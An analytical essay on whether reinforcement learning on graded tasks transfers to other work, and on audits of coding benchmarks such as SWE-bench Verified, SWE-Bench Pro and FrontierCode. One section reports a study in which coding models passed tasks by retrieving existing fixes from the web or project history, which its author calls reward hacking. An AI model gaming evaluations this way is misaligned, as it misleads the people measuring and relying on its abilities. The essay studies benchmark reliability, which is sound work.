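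The finding that RLVR did much less damage than imitation is better supported. RLVR reinforces a model's own successful attempts, whereas imitation trains it to reproduce text that another model wrote. Huan and colleagues looked for tokens in each trained model's answers that the original model would have ranked differently. In a resignation email, they found 14 such tokens for the RLVR model and 158 for the imitation-trained model. The 158 included many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", so the model was apparently writing the email as if it were working through a mathematics problem.

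*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found less transfer from RLVR. The study tested 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on tests of knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Scores outside the trained subjects fell for 12 of the 18 models, three of them by more than 20 points.

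Those models came from different developers with different methods, so Hu and colleagues also trained some themselves. After RLVR on mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 on everything else. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 on everything else, and both gains were statistically significant. The researchers emphasize that the gap between mathematics and everything else was about 5 points for each model, but someone who wants help with other work would also care whether performance there rose or fell.

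### Subjects that need their own training

Some domains benefit more than others from training in a different domain. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a set of 92,000 tasks with graders in six domains. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 tasks from one domain at a time, then tested them on all six.

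Models readily improved at mathematics, code and science when trained in other domains. They made meaningful gains on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (working out what a program does without running it) only when trained on those tasks. Two 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics scored 1% or less on zebra puzzles, which involve working out who owns what from a list of clues. The Guru model of the same size, trained on all six domains, scored 39%.

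Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining data contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning of any kind can bring out those abilities. They didn't measure this exposure, and the difficulty of the tests could also explain part of the pattern. Within mathematics and code, the easier tests gained more from training on other domains than the harder ones did. Some of the logic and simulation tests had the lowest starting scores.

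The difficulty of the training tasks also affects transfer. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024 when it was trained mostly on hard mathematics problems instead of a full range of difficulty. Its score on HumanEval, the set of short programming exercises, was 9.2 points lower. A developer who picks hard problems to do well on a hard benchmark may therefore lose some transfer to easier tasks.

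### From mathematics to conversation and writing

All of those tests are graded against stored answers or by programs. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a controlled test of far transfer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. They then tested it on mathematics, coding and two sets of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. For the open-ended requests, a language model compares each response with one from a reference model.

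| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, with a grader | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, with a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat requests, with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics alone produced 45% of the gain that chat training produced on AlpacaEval, and 71% on Arena-Hard. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the shares were 43% and 59%. This is a lot of transfer to tasks so unlike mathematics, but the starting model had never learned to act as an assistant, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer requests properly, which a finished chatbot can already do.

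Another of their experiments is closer to the case of a finished chatbot. When they trained the model on chat first and then on mathematics with a grader, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, but its Arena-Hard score barely changed. Training in the opposite order gave the best MATH-500 score, 83.2, and an Arena-Hard score of 80.3, but an AlpacaEval score of only 48.8.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) concludes that skills from RLVR do not generalize well to open-ended tasks. Its results are more favourable to RLVR when the trained model is compared with the untrained one. The table shows four versions of Qwen2.5-7B and their results on WildBench, a set of real user requests scored from −100 to 100.

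| Version | WildBench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | −65.8 | 39.1 |
| RLVR on mathematics | 4.9 | 53.2 |
| Developer's general-purpose assistant | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on chat requests | 22.2 | 54.0 |

The mathematics-trained model was well behind on everyday requests, but in creative writing it beat the general-purpose assistant and almost matched the model trained on chat.

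*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) describes training three Qwen3 models of different sizes on a word-association game similar to Codenames, a graded task closer in content to creative work. Story writing improved in all three, and the largest model improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity. But the smaller models lost some variety. The smallest model's score on one vocabulary measure fell from 0.20 to 0.10.

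Narrow training can cause large losses. *Vero* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, reports that training one model on any single category of task other than captioning lowered its score for captioning and following instructions by 15.8 to 35.5 points. Mixing the categories removed the loss.

### What human readers preferred

Language models judged the conversation and writing in Yin and colleagues' experiments, and most of it in Bhaskar and colleagues'. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), the judges were seven students of English or psychology, who read 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model had written each story and chose the better one in each pair.

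Twenty of the pairs compared stories by DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model and differ mainly in R1's reasoning training. R1 won 42.9% of the votes, with a 95% interval from 27.4% to 57.5%, which includes 50%. Readers found R1's stories more emotionally provoking (61.4%), the only one of five specific qualities on which the difference was statistically significant. GPT-5, a reasoning model, won 60.0% to 62.9% of votes against the older GPT-4o, but the intervals for those results also included 50%, and the two models probably differ in many ways besides reasoning.

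A panel of language models, set up to agree with earlier human ratings, preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of all pairs and in 95% of the DeepSeek pairs. If other model judges have a similar bias, they could make far transfer look larger than it is. Yin and colleagues repeated their judging with a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also ranked chat training above mathematics training, but both judges could have the same bias.

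The human result doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, because DeepSeek also trained R1 with reward models for tasks such as creative writing. None of these experiments both trained a model only on graded tasks and had people rate its open-ended work before and after training.

### Why most studies stop at near transfer

Cost is the main reason. During training, Cheng and colleagues ran 13 automatically graded tests every ten steps. Readers in the story study each received $100 for work spread over a week, and the interval for the DeepSeek comparison was still 30 points wide. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) calls human evaluation the gold standard for creative writing, but also expensive, slow and prone to disagreement between raters.

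The evidence about transfer therefore has its own selection problem. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) uses 14 test sets, all in mathematics, code, logic, simulation, tables and science. Even the tasks that Huan and colleagues call "non-reasoning" have answers that a program can grade. An average over such tests can show that a model has improved at many kinds of gradable task, but not whether it gives better advice or writes duller prose.

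Automatic tests can also detect much smaller effects. Hu and colleagues established a gain of 1.4 points, whereas the 42.9% in the story study was not statistically distinguishable from an even split. A reader who counts statistically significant results will therefore find many for near transfer and few for far transfer, even if the true effects are the same size.

The bias can also make RLVR look worse. One finance-trained model in Hu and colleagues' study fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Both scores are far below what guessing would score, so we can infer little about medical knowledge from the drop. A person reading the same answers might have seen no loss.

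### General habits or a one-time lift?

The best argument for broad transfer is that some habits are useful almost everywhere. Toner's examples are noticing a mistake and going back, and breaking a problem into parts. A model that learns these on equations could use them to plan a trip or check a contract. Toner also points to earlier research in which adding code to pretraining data improved reasoning on problems unrelated to code. The large gains in coding, conversation and creative writing after training only on mathematics fit this account. Partial transfer could also be enough if a little training in each new area made up the difference.

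*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the opposing view, that RLVR gains stay close to the trained tasks and a model's breadth comes from pretraining. It compares thinking and non-thinking versions of three models. Thinking added 44 to 49 points on AIME 2025 but less than 1 point on WritingBench. WritingBench scores started at 71 to 79 out of 100, which left less room to improve, but MATH-500 scores started even higher and still rose by 7 to 10 points. The models often checked their work and backtracked when solving mathematics problems, but rarely did either when writing, where they mostly planned.

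Reasoning may not help much with judging creative work either. In *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), turning on reasoning did almost nothing to improve agreement between three models' creativity ratings of images and people's ratings. The largest gain was 0.012, and in one case agreement fell by 0.075.

Liu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of reflecting on a draft and revising it, and rewarded useful revisions. Its WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 83.8, compared with 78.4 for reinforcement learning without this preparation. Checking and revising therefore probably help with writing, as the first view predicts, but these behaviors had not transferred to writing without further training.

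In Yin and colleagues' study, chat training, which used no reference answers, improved mathematics and coding almost as much as mathematics training did. In Hu and colleagues' study, a model trained on knowledge-heavy questions became better at mathematics and worse at knowledge-heavy questions. If nearly any reinforcement learning improves mathematics, much of the apparent transfer may be abilities from pretraining that the training brings out, as the experiments with random rewards also suggested. Yin and colleagues suggest instead that a good reward model gives sound reasoning high scores in conversation too, so reasoning habits could spread in both directions.

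If the gains on other work come from general habits, they should keep growing as training continues, but if they come from abilities left over from pretraining, they should run out. General-Reasoner-4B, a model from another group, provides a rough test. Its developers trained it on 46 times as many questions as Yin and colleagues used, from the same source and with the same grader. It scored 4 points higher than Yin and colleagues' model on AIME and 11 points higher on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. It did no better on open-ended requests, scoring 30.3 against 35.1 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 against 65.9 on Arena-Hard. Hu and colleagues likewise found that the gap between trained and untrained subjects widened during training, then levelled off.

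On this evidence, graded training seems more likely to produce broad gains early and narrower ones later than to produce steady general transfer. In the formula, t would start high and fall as training continued, so selection would account for more of each new gain. This conclusion is tentative because General-Reasoner's training differed in other ways and Hu and colleagues tracked only a very small model.

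### From small models to frontier models

These experiments can show that a kind of transfer is possible and which changes in training increase or reduce it. The amounts of transfer they measure are unlikely to carry over to the leading companies' models. Yin and colleagues' main training runs lasted about three hours on eight graphics processors, with 60 rounds of updates, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Most of the experiments also used Qwen models, which respond unusually well to reinforcement learning on mathematics.

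Larger models might transfer more, but the evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found much the same pattern across domains at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the trained subject relative to other subjects, the opposite of what we would expect from broad transfer. But in Cheng and colleagues' tests on AIME, the 32-billion-parameter Guru model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts, while the smaller one lost its lead at 64. Size changes what reinforcement learning can do within a subject, so it could also change transfer at scales nobody has tested publicly.

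The leading companies also don't train on mathematics alone. When Yin and colleagues replaced half of the mathematics problems with chat requests and used one reward model for both, the model kept its mathematics score and gained 19.7 points on AlpacaEval. Mixing training this way can avoid most of the losses described above, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an improvement in hard-to-grade work came from transfer or from direct training. Toner had this difficulty with OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, but Toner couldn't tell whether the company had found a way to grade such tasks at scale, or whether earlier training on mathematics and code meant that a small amount of new training was enough.

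## Benchmark audits and replacement tests

Evaluators can also inspect the tests that models take, or give the models new ones. If a score falls when an evaluator closes a loophole or replaces the questions, part of the original score may have come from something other than the ability people wanted to measure. In 2026, evaluators ran such checks on several widely used coding benchmarks and a popular index of overall AI ability.

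### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Three engineers had already independently reviewed each of the 1,699 candidates from which the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified were chosen. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures.

It chose the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82:

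| Fault | Share of the 138 | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for features missing from the task description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

One narrow test comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The task is to make pylint's diagrams show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which the human fix introduced but the task description doesn't mention. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check what its code does.

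One of the wide tests comes from a sympy pull request that fixed three bugs. The hidden tests check all three fixes, but the task description covers only one, so a model can do exactly what it was asked and still fail.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model often failed. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of all 500. The audit could also easily have missed faults that inflate scores, because a model is unlikely to keep failing a problem whose tests accept wrong answers.

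If the 82 faulty problems were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the improvement over the previous six months, although OpenAI doesn't report how many of them earlier models had solved.

### Evidence that models had seen the solutions

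A model can pass an unfair test if it learned the unstated requirement during training. The tests for one task from the web framework Django require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1, and decided to implement it. It could have learned this from Django's public release notes without having seen the benchmark itself.

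OpenAI then looked for more direct evidence of exposure. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the human fix, and had it question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns each to find out what they had memorized. Because GPT-5 could have revealed the answer itself, a separate model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

All three models reproduced the human fix or specific wording from the problem for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task's description and fix when given only the task's ID. The published GPT-5.2 example is less convincing because a good programmer could have guessed the fix from the hint. The hint was that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is None, and the fix was mostly a check for that.

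OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gives no figures for this or for how many solutions each model had memorized. The audit therefore shows that exposure affected models from three companies, but not how much it raised their scores.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real-world software development. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The evidence best supports this conclusion for the last few points of improvement, because 82 faulty problems can't explain most of the much larger earlier gains.

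### How each fault affects scores

Scores fall when tests reject correct work and rise when they check too little. Seeing solutions in training raises scores on any task, but it matters most when the instructions don't determine what will pass. For example, a model that has memorized the pylint fix will give the function the required name, get_annotation, which a skilled programmer who has never seen the fix has little reason to choose.

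Exposure can therefore turn a fault that understates ability into one that overstates progress. Suppose 16% of a benchmark's tasks require unstated details. One model solves every other task but can't guess these details, so it scores 84%. A second model solves only 90% of the other tasks but has memorized all the unstated details, so it scores 0.84 × 90 + 16 = 91.6% despite being worse at programming. The earlier formula for overstatement added exposure and grader error as separate terms, but here the extra points come from the two together.

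Researchers who build training tasks by SWE-bench's method, from other projects' pull requests, risk building the same faults into their rewards.

### The replacement also had faulty tests

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. OpenAI's probes had found fewer and milder signs of exposure on that benchmark, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. But the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

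This time, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers assessed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

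Some faults were tiny. *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a post by the software company Hyrax, describes a text-formatting task whose instructions showed one space before a character, while the hidden tests required two.

Unlike the first audit, this one also found tests that accepted incomplete work. Thin coverage was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. The higher figure suggests this kind of fault is easy to miss. The true number of broken tasks could be higher than either count, because the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag received no detailed review.

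### What a score of 80.3% implies

A model can still pass some broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes and 144 failures. Even if every failure was on a broken task, the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks in the lower count, or 105 of the 249 in the higher one.

Thin coverage can't explain all of these passes. It was the main fault in only about 30 tasks in the lower count and 69 in the higher one. That leaves at least 26 or 36 passes, respectively, on tasks where the main problem was an overly strict test, a missing requirement or misleading instructions. In those cases, the model may have worked out the required detail from the rest of the project, guessed it, remembered it or looked it up.

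The same arithmetic limits what we can infer from the score about the other tasks. I call these tasks "sound" here, meaning only that neither review counted them as broken.

| | 200 tasks broken | 249 tasks broken |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Lowest possible pass rate on sound tasks | 73% | 70% |
| Highest possible pass rate on sound tasks | 100% | 100% |

The lowest figures hold if the model passed every broken task, and the highest hold if it failed only broken ones. The range is far too wide to rank leading models that are a few points apart.

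Broken tasks can't explain the whole rise from 23.3%. Even in the extreme case where all 170 early passes were on sound tasks and the later model passed all 249 broken ones, the pass rate on sound tasks would have doubled from 35% to 70%. This calculation doesn't show whether the models solved those tasks themselves.

### Looking up the answer

SWE-Bench Pro tasks come from bugs that people have already fixed, so a model with internet access can sometimes find the fix. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports how often this happened in tests at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. An AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved an existing fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's saved history.

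Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and reran the tests. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Claude Opus 4.8 could probably have passed most of the tasks behind the 63% figure without looking up the fix. With access open, it passed about 637 tasks, about 401 with retrieval and 236 without. With access closed, it passed about 534. If those included the same 236, it must also have passed about 298 of the 401, or roughly three-quarters, without retrieval.

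Retrieval had a larger effect on apparent progress. These are some of the results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses several programming languages:

| Model and effort setting | Access open | Access closed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
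| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, the score rose by 14.8 points with access open but only 6.0 with access closed. Closing access therefore removed about 60% of the apparent gain. The GPT models show no such trend, so newer models don't always depend more on retrieval.

The closed scores aren't perfect measures of ability either. A model may still remember a fix from training, which would make its score too high. Blocking the internet also prevents legitimate research, such as reading documentation, which could make the score too low. Jain notes that the size of the effect depends on the prompt, and that models tried to retrieve fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject and promotes its own private benchmark, but it also reported that its own model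 had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

Other evaluators had taken similar precautions. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI ran that benchmark without network access and deleted any project history dated after the reported bug. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub in its SWE-Bench Pro tests, but warned that the official version in Harbor, the evaluation framework, might still be vulnerable. Published scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from tests with different loopholes.

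### A new index and a wider gap

Replacing the questions is another way to look for inflated scores. The Intelligence Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a weighted average of results from several benchmarks. During 2026 the firm shifted weight to held-out tests, whose questions or answers it keeps from developers. These tests' share of the index doubled to 40% in September, which Artificial Analysis (2026) said would prevent gaming. It rose to 45% later that month and to 60% in version 5, released on October 27.

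Four days earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release its weights, the parameters others need to run it. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page, the model scored 55 on the old index and ranked fourth, 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. On version 5 it scored 46, while Claude stayed at 58. Artificial Analysis (2026) described this as the open-weight gap widening from 3 points to 12. Pearl (2026) reported in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* that Kimi had dropped to ninth place, and linked the new index to efforts to curb "benchmaxxing", or preparing models with test questions found online.

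Kimi hadn't changed in those four days, so changes to the index must account for the drop. But the held-out share rose by just 15 percentage points, and according to Artificial Analysis's version history, the new index also removed three benchmarks, replaced or revised others, and changed the weights.

Readers can use the published scores to work out where most of the 12-point gap comes from. Each test contributes the difference between the two models' scores on that test, multiplied by the test's weight.

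| Test in version 5 | Held out? | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2 (physics) | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| Five other tests | Mostly | 50% | | | about 1 or less |

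Kimi's FrontierCode score is an upper limit, because Artificial Analysis named another model as the best open-weight one on that test, with 28%.

More than half of the gap comes from two public tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science. Artificial Analysis kept the five tests in the last row from the old index, with revisions to some. These five add very little to the gap, even though held-out tests make up 35 of their 50 points of weight. If Kimi's old score had depended mainly on having seen public questions, it should have done much worse on the held-out tests.

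FrontierCode, a held-out coding test, provides the best evidence that exposure to public tests raises scores. Kimi led all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of command-line tasks, but trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by at least 18 points on FrontierCode. However, FrontierCode also grades work differently, by whether a project's maintainer would accept it, so exposure may not explain the whole gap.

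The new index gives science more weight, which could also have hurt Kimi's result. Pearl quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu as saying that Chinese AI companies had "not prioritized" mathematics and science "at all". Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists coding, 3D modelling and financial research as the model's major advances, which fits Hsu's explanation.

Harder tests can also widen a gap. For CritPt v2, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 questions that seven leading models had answered correctly on every attempt. Removing such questions spreads the scores out, whether or not any model has seen the test.

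Other companies' models also changed scores. GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53 on the old index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On version 5, GPT-6 Astra rose to 57 and Gemini 4 Argon fell to 50. Because several models had close scores on the old index, modest changes in the tests could move a model several places.

The wider gap was still about 11 to 12 points in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On a separate Artificial Analysis index that tracks progress over time, Kimi matched an earlier proprietary American model within 93 days.

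### One model before and after more reinforcement learning

Kimi's results also offer some evidence about training on similar tasks. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier model, K3, much more reinforcement learning across several hundred domains, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language article *刚刚，Kimi K3.1 Pro杀进全球前四，Agent第一！*. The K3 scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* page.

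| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 12.6% | 67% | 54 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 8.1% | 34% | 26 |
| HLE-Diamond | 26.9% | 37% | 10 |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | 40.5% | 45% | 5 |

Wallstreetcn reports that K3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher than K3 on the old index. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a single public test with a 10% weight, accounted for about 5 of those points.

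The gain was half as large on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has the same format but different subject matter, and much smaller on the two question-and-answer tests. We would expect this pattern if Moonshot had trained the model heavily on command-line tasks and the improvement carried over only partly to other work. Exposure to Terminal-Bench 4.0 during training could produce a similar pattern, and we can't check for it directly because Moonshot's training data isn't public.

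K3's starting score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 may also have been unusually low. K3 scored 85.0% on the previous version, but Artificial Analysis changed both the tasks and the software that connects models to the command line. Part of the later gain could come from learning to work with that software.

### What held-out tests can and can't fix

Held-out tests deal with exposure directly, because a model can't memorize questions and answers its developer has never had. Comparing scores on public and held-out versions of a test can also help measure exposure. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, reports that in September Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the best score on both the public part of SWE-Bench Pro (61.5%) and the part built from private company code (51.5%). The 10-point difference could come from exposure, but the private code may also be harder to work with.

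A fairer comparison needs public and private questions of equal difficulty. Artificial Analysis did this for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, by choosing a public subset on which models' results match those on the private set. If a later model does much better on the public questions, exposure to them will be a likely reason.

Keeping a test's questions or answers private doesn't fully protect it. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the questions there, so their secrecy depends partly on the developer not keeping them for training. If only the answers are private, a developer can pay experts to work them out.

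Keeping a test private also makes its faults harder for outsiders to find. OpenAI could audit both coding benchmarks because it had the tasks, the tests and the human fixes. Cognition claims in *Introducing FrontierCode* that its benchmark accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, but outsiders can't check this thoroughly without access to the tasks. An independent auditor could inspect a private test without publishing it. In October, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. The reviews classify benchmarks as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge.

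A company can still train on tasks similar to those in a private test with a perfect grader, so the overstatement from selection remains. In the earlier hypothetical, selection accounted for 14 of the 24 points of overstatement. Removing those 14 points would require testing the 70% of the work that the benchmarks left out.

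## The same work graded by software and by people

A held-out test can rule out memorized answers, but its grader may still pass work that nobody would use. The most direct way to measure grader error is to have a program and a person mark the same work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has done this twice with code.

### Eighteen tasks from two projects

In the first study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent couldn't see the tests those developers had written, and METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

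The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 points either way. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 runs by hand, each on a different task. They found that the project could not merge the work (add it to its main code) as it stood from any of the 15, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
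|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the runs that passed had about as many problems as the runs that failed. Four runs is a very small sample, but the pattern suggests that passing was only weakly related to how well the rest of the job was done.

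METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the agent's 15 changes mergeable, and 26 minutes if the change had passed the tests, which is about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task. So the agent might have saved some work even though it never produced a finished change. These estimates are very rough, and METR's staff made them, not the original developers.

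The two projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing. A small company might have accepted some of the same code.

### Maintainers as the second grader

In METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They weren't told who had written each patch. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers either accepted a patch or asked for changes. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier on the AI patches.

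Reviewers reject human work too, so METR included as a control 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' test scores were still 24.2 points higher than their scores from maintainers (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR's summary is that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were unfit to merge.

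The control sample has only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points. Even 15 points is a large error for a benchmark on which companies compete over one or two points.

METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 tasks, and found valid ones for only one task. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found many overly strict tests and explained that developers write them to check one specific change, not to define what any correct solution must do. But neither sample was random, and OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up.

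Some of the maintainers' objections were about style, but others were that a patch didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't do better. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review.

The gap looks even larger when METR expresses it as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and 8 minutes when maintainers did. SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, so both numbers involve some extrapolation.

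### Turning maintainers' standards into a score

Paying maintainers to review every new model's patches would be slow. For FrontierCode, launched in June 2026, the AI company Cognition instead asks maintainers to write down their standards in advance. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own models, so it has a commercial interest in how models rank and in persuading customers that ordinary tests don't capture their needs.

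The first version had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, and the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. They separated blockers, which would make them reject a change, from less serious criteria such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets, so a patch that clears every blocker but misses criteria worth 20% of the total weight scores 80%. A model's score is the average over five runs of each task. Because a patch can clear every blocker and still score less than 100%, the share of a model's patches that clear every blocker is at least as high as its score.

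Unit tests check some of the criteria. Other checks limit which files a patch may change, or confirm that the agent's own tests fail on the original code. A language model judges qualities such as readability. Another model can adapt the tests to the names a patch uses, which should keep a correct solution from failing over a function's name, as in the pylint task.

One task from a C++ project asks for a new function that prints every warning message. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the others directly to the error output. The user would see the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. The patch still fails a blocking requirement, because if someone later changed where the new function sends its messages, only the first line would go to the new place.

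Nobody reviews the individual patches, so FrontierCode's grades only predict what a maintainer would decide. Cognition claims an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but its post describes this in one place as accepting fewer wrong solutions and in another as making fewer errors of both kinds, accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, which covers a later revision, takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard and labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

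Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one place and similar code nearby has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
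| SWE-2 (Cognition's own) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
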